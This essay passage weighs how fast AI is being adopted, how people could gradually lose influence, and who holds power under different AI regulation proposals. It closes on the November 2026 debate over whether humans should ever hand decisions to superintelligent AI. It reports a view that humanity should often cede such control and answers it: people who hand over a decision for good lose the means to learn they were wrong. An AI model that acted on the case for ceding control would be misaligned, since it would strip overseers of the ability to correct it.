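The evidence from 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account in ordinary workplaces and counts against it in a few important ones. Americans worked slightly more hours in the second quarter than a year earlier, so employers had not replaced enough people to show up in the totals. But new models reach users far faster than electricity did. Anthropic's Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people within three days of its release. They still had to find good uses for it, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as the slow part.

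Adoption has been quick at the AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code. Pachocki expects AI increasingly to drive its own development, which can happen without any hospital or benefits office adopting it. Some effects on the public don't depend on adoption either. The software flaws that Ball describes put people at risk whether or not they had ever used AI.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are nevertheless right that most of the economy will adopt AI slowly, people could still lose influence gradually, but the loss would be easier to handle. In the earlier example of the labour share, a fall of 0.2 points a year took four years longer to detect than a fall of 0.5, but the share had lost two points when the fall was detected, instead of three.

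The hiring experiments and the Dutch childcare benefits affair make their confidence in human supervisors harder to accept. Competition also tends to deprive supervisors of the time and independent information they need.

Their warning about concentrated power applies strongly to Sanders and Casar's department, which would monitor developers at every stage and decide which systems must be destroyed. The country's executive has already withdrawn a model through a letter that gave no details. The warning applies less to a common ceiling such as Pachocki's, which would hold back the leaders and let smaller companies catch up. Power might then become less concentrated, at least if the leaders don't secretly keep better models for themselves. Doing nothing also risks concentrating power. Kulveit and colleagues expect the owners of AI to gain influence as everyone else loses it.

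### Should people ever hand over the decision?

In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Altman told the *New York Times* on 18 November that he and Brockman thought this would be a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). A week later, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand over such power and in many cases should.

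The employees' view is worth considering because, if a machine really did judge better and more fairly than any official, keeping a person in charge would mean accepting worse decisions, each of which would harm someone. Duvenaud makes the same point when he compares a human surgeon to a child with a knife. The reply is that people who hand over a decision permanently also give up the means of finding out that they were wrong.

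Amodei told *Newsweek* that it was "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car.

Most people would probably accept that distinction, but it gets harder to apply as machines take on more tasks. Driving one lorry is a task, but if machines drive all of them, Duvenaud's truckers can no longer protest by parking their lorries outside parliament. Robodebt also automated a task, dividing a woman's yearly income by 26, and its officials never had to propose that a computer should govern anyone.

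Altman said that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. The November argument was almost entirely about design. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for "deliberate choices about the kind of world we want to build", and a company or a parliament can make such a choice about superintelligence, because somebody would have to build it. But control could pass by accident without anyone choosing that outcome, for example when an office manager, with good reason, doesn't replace the last caseworker when she retires.
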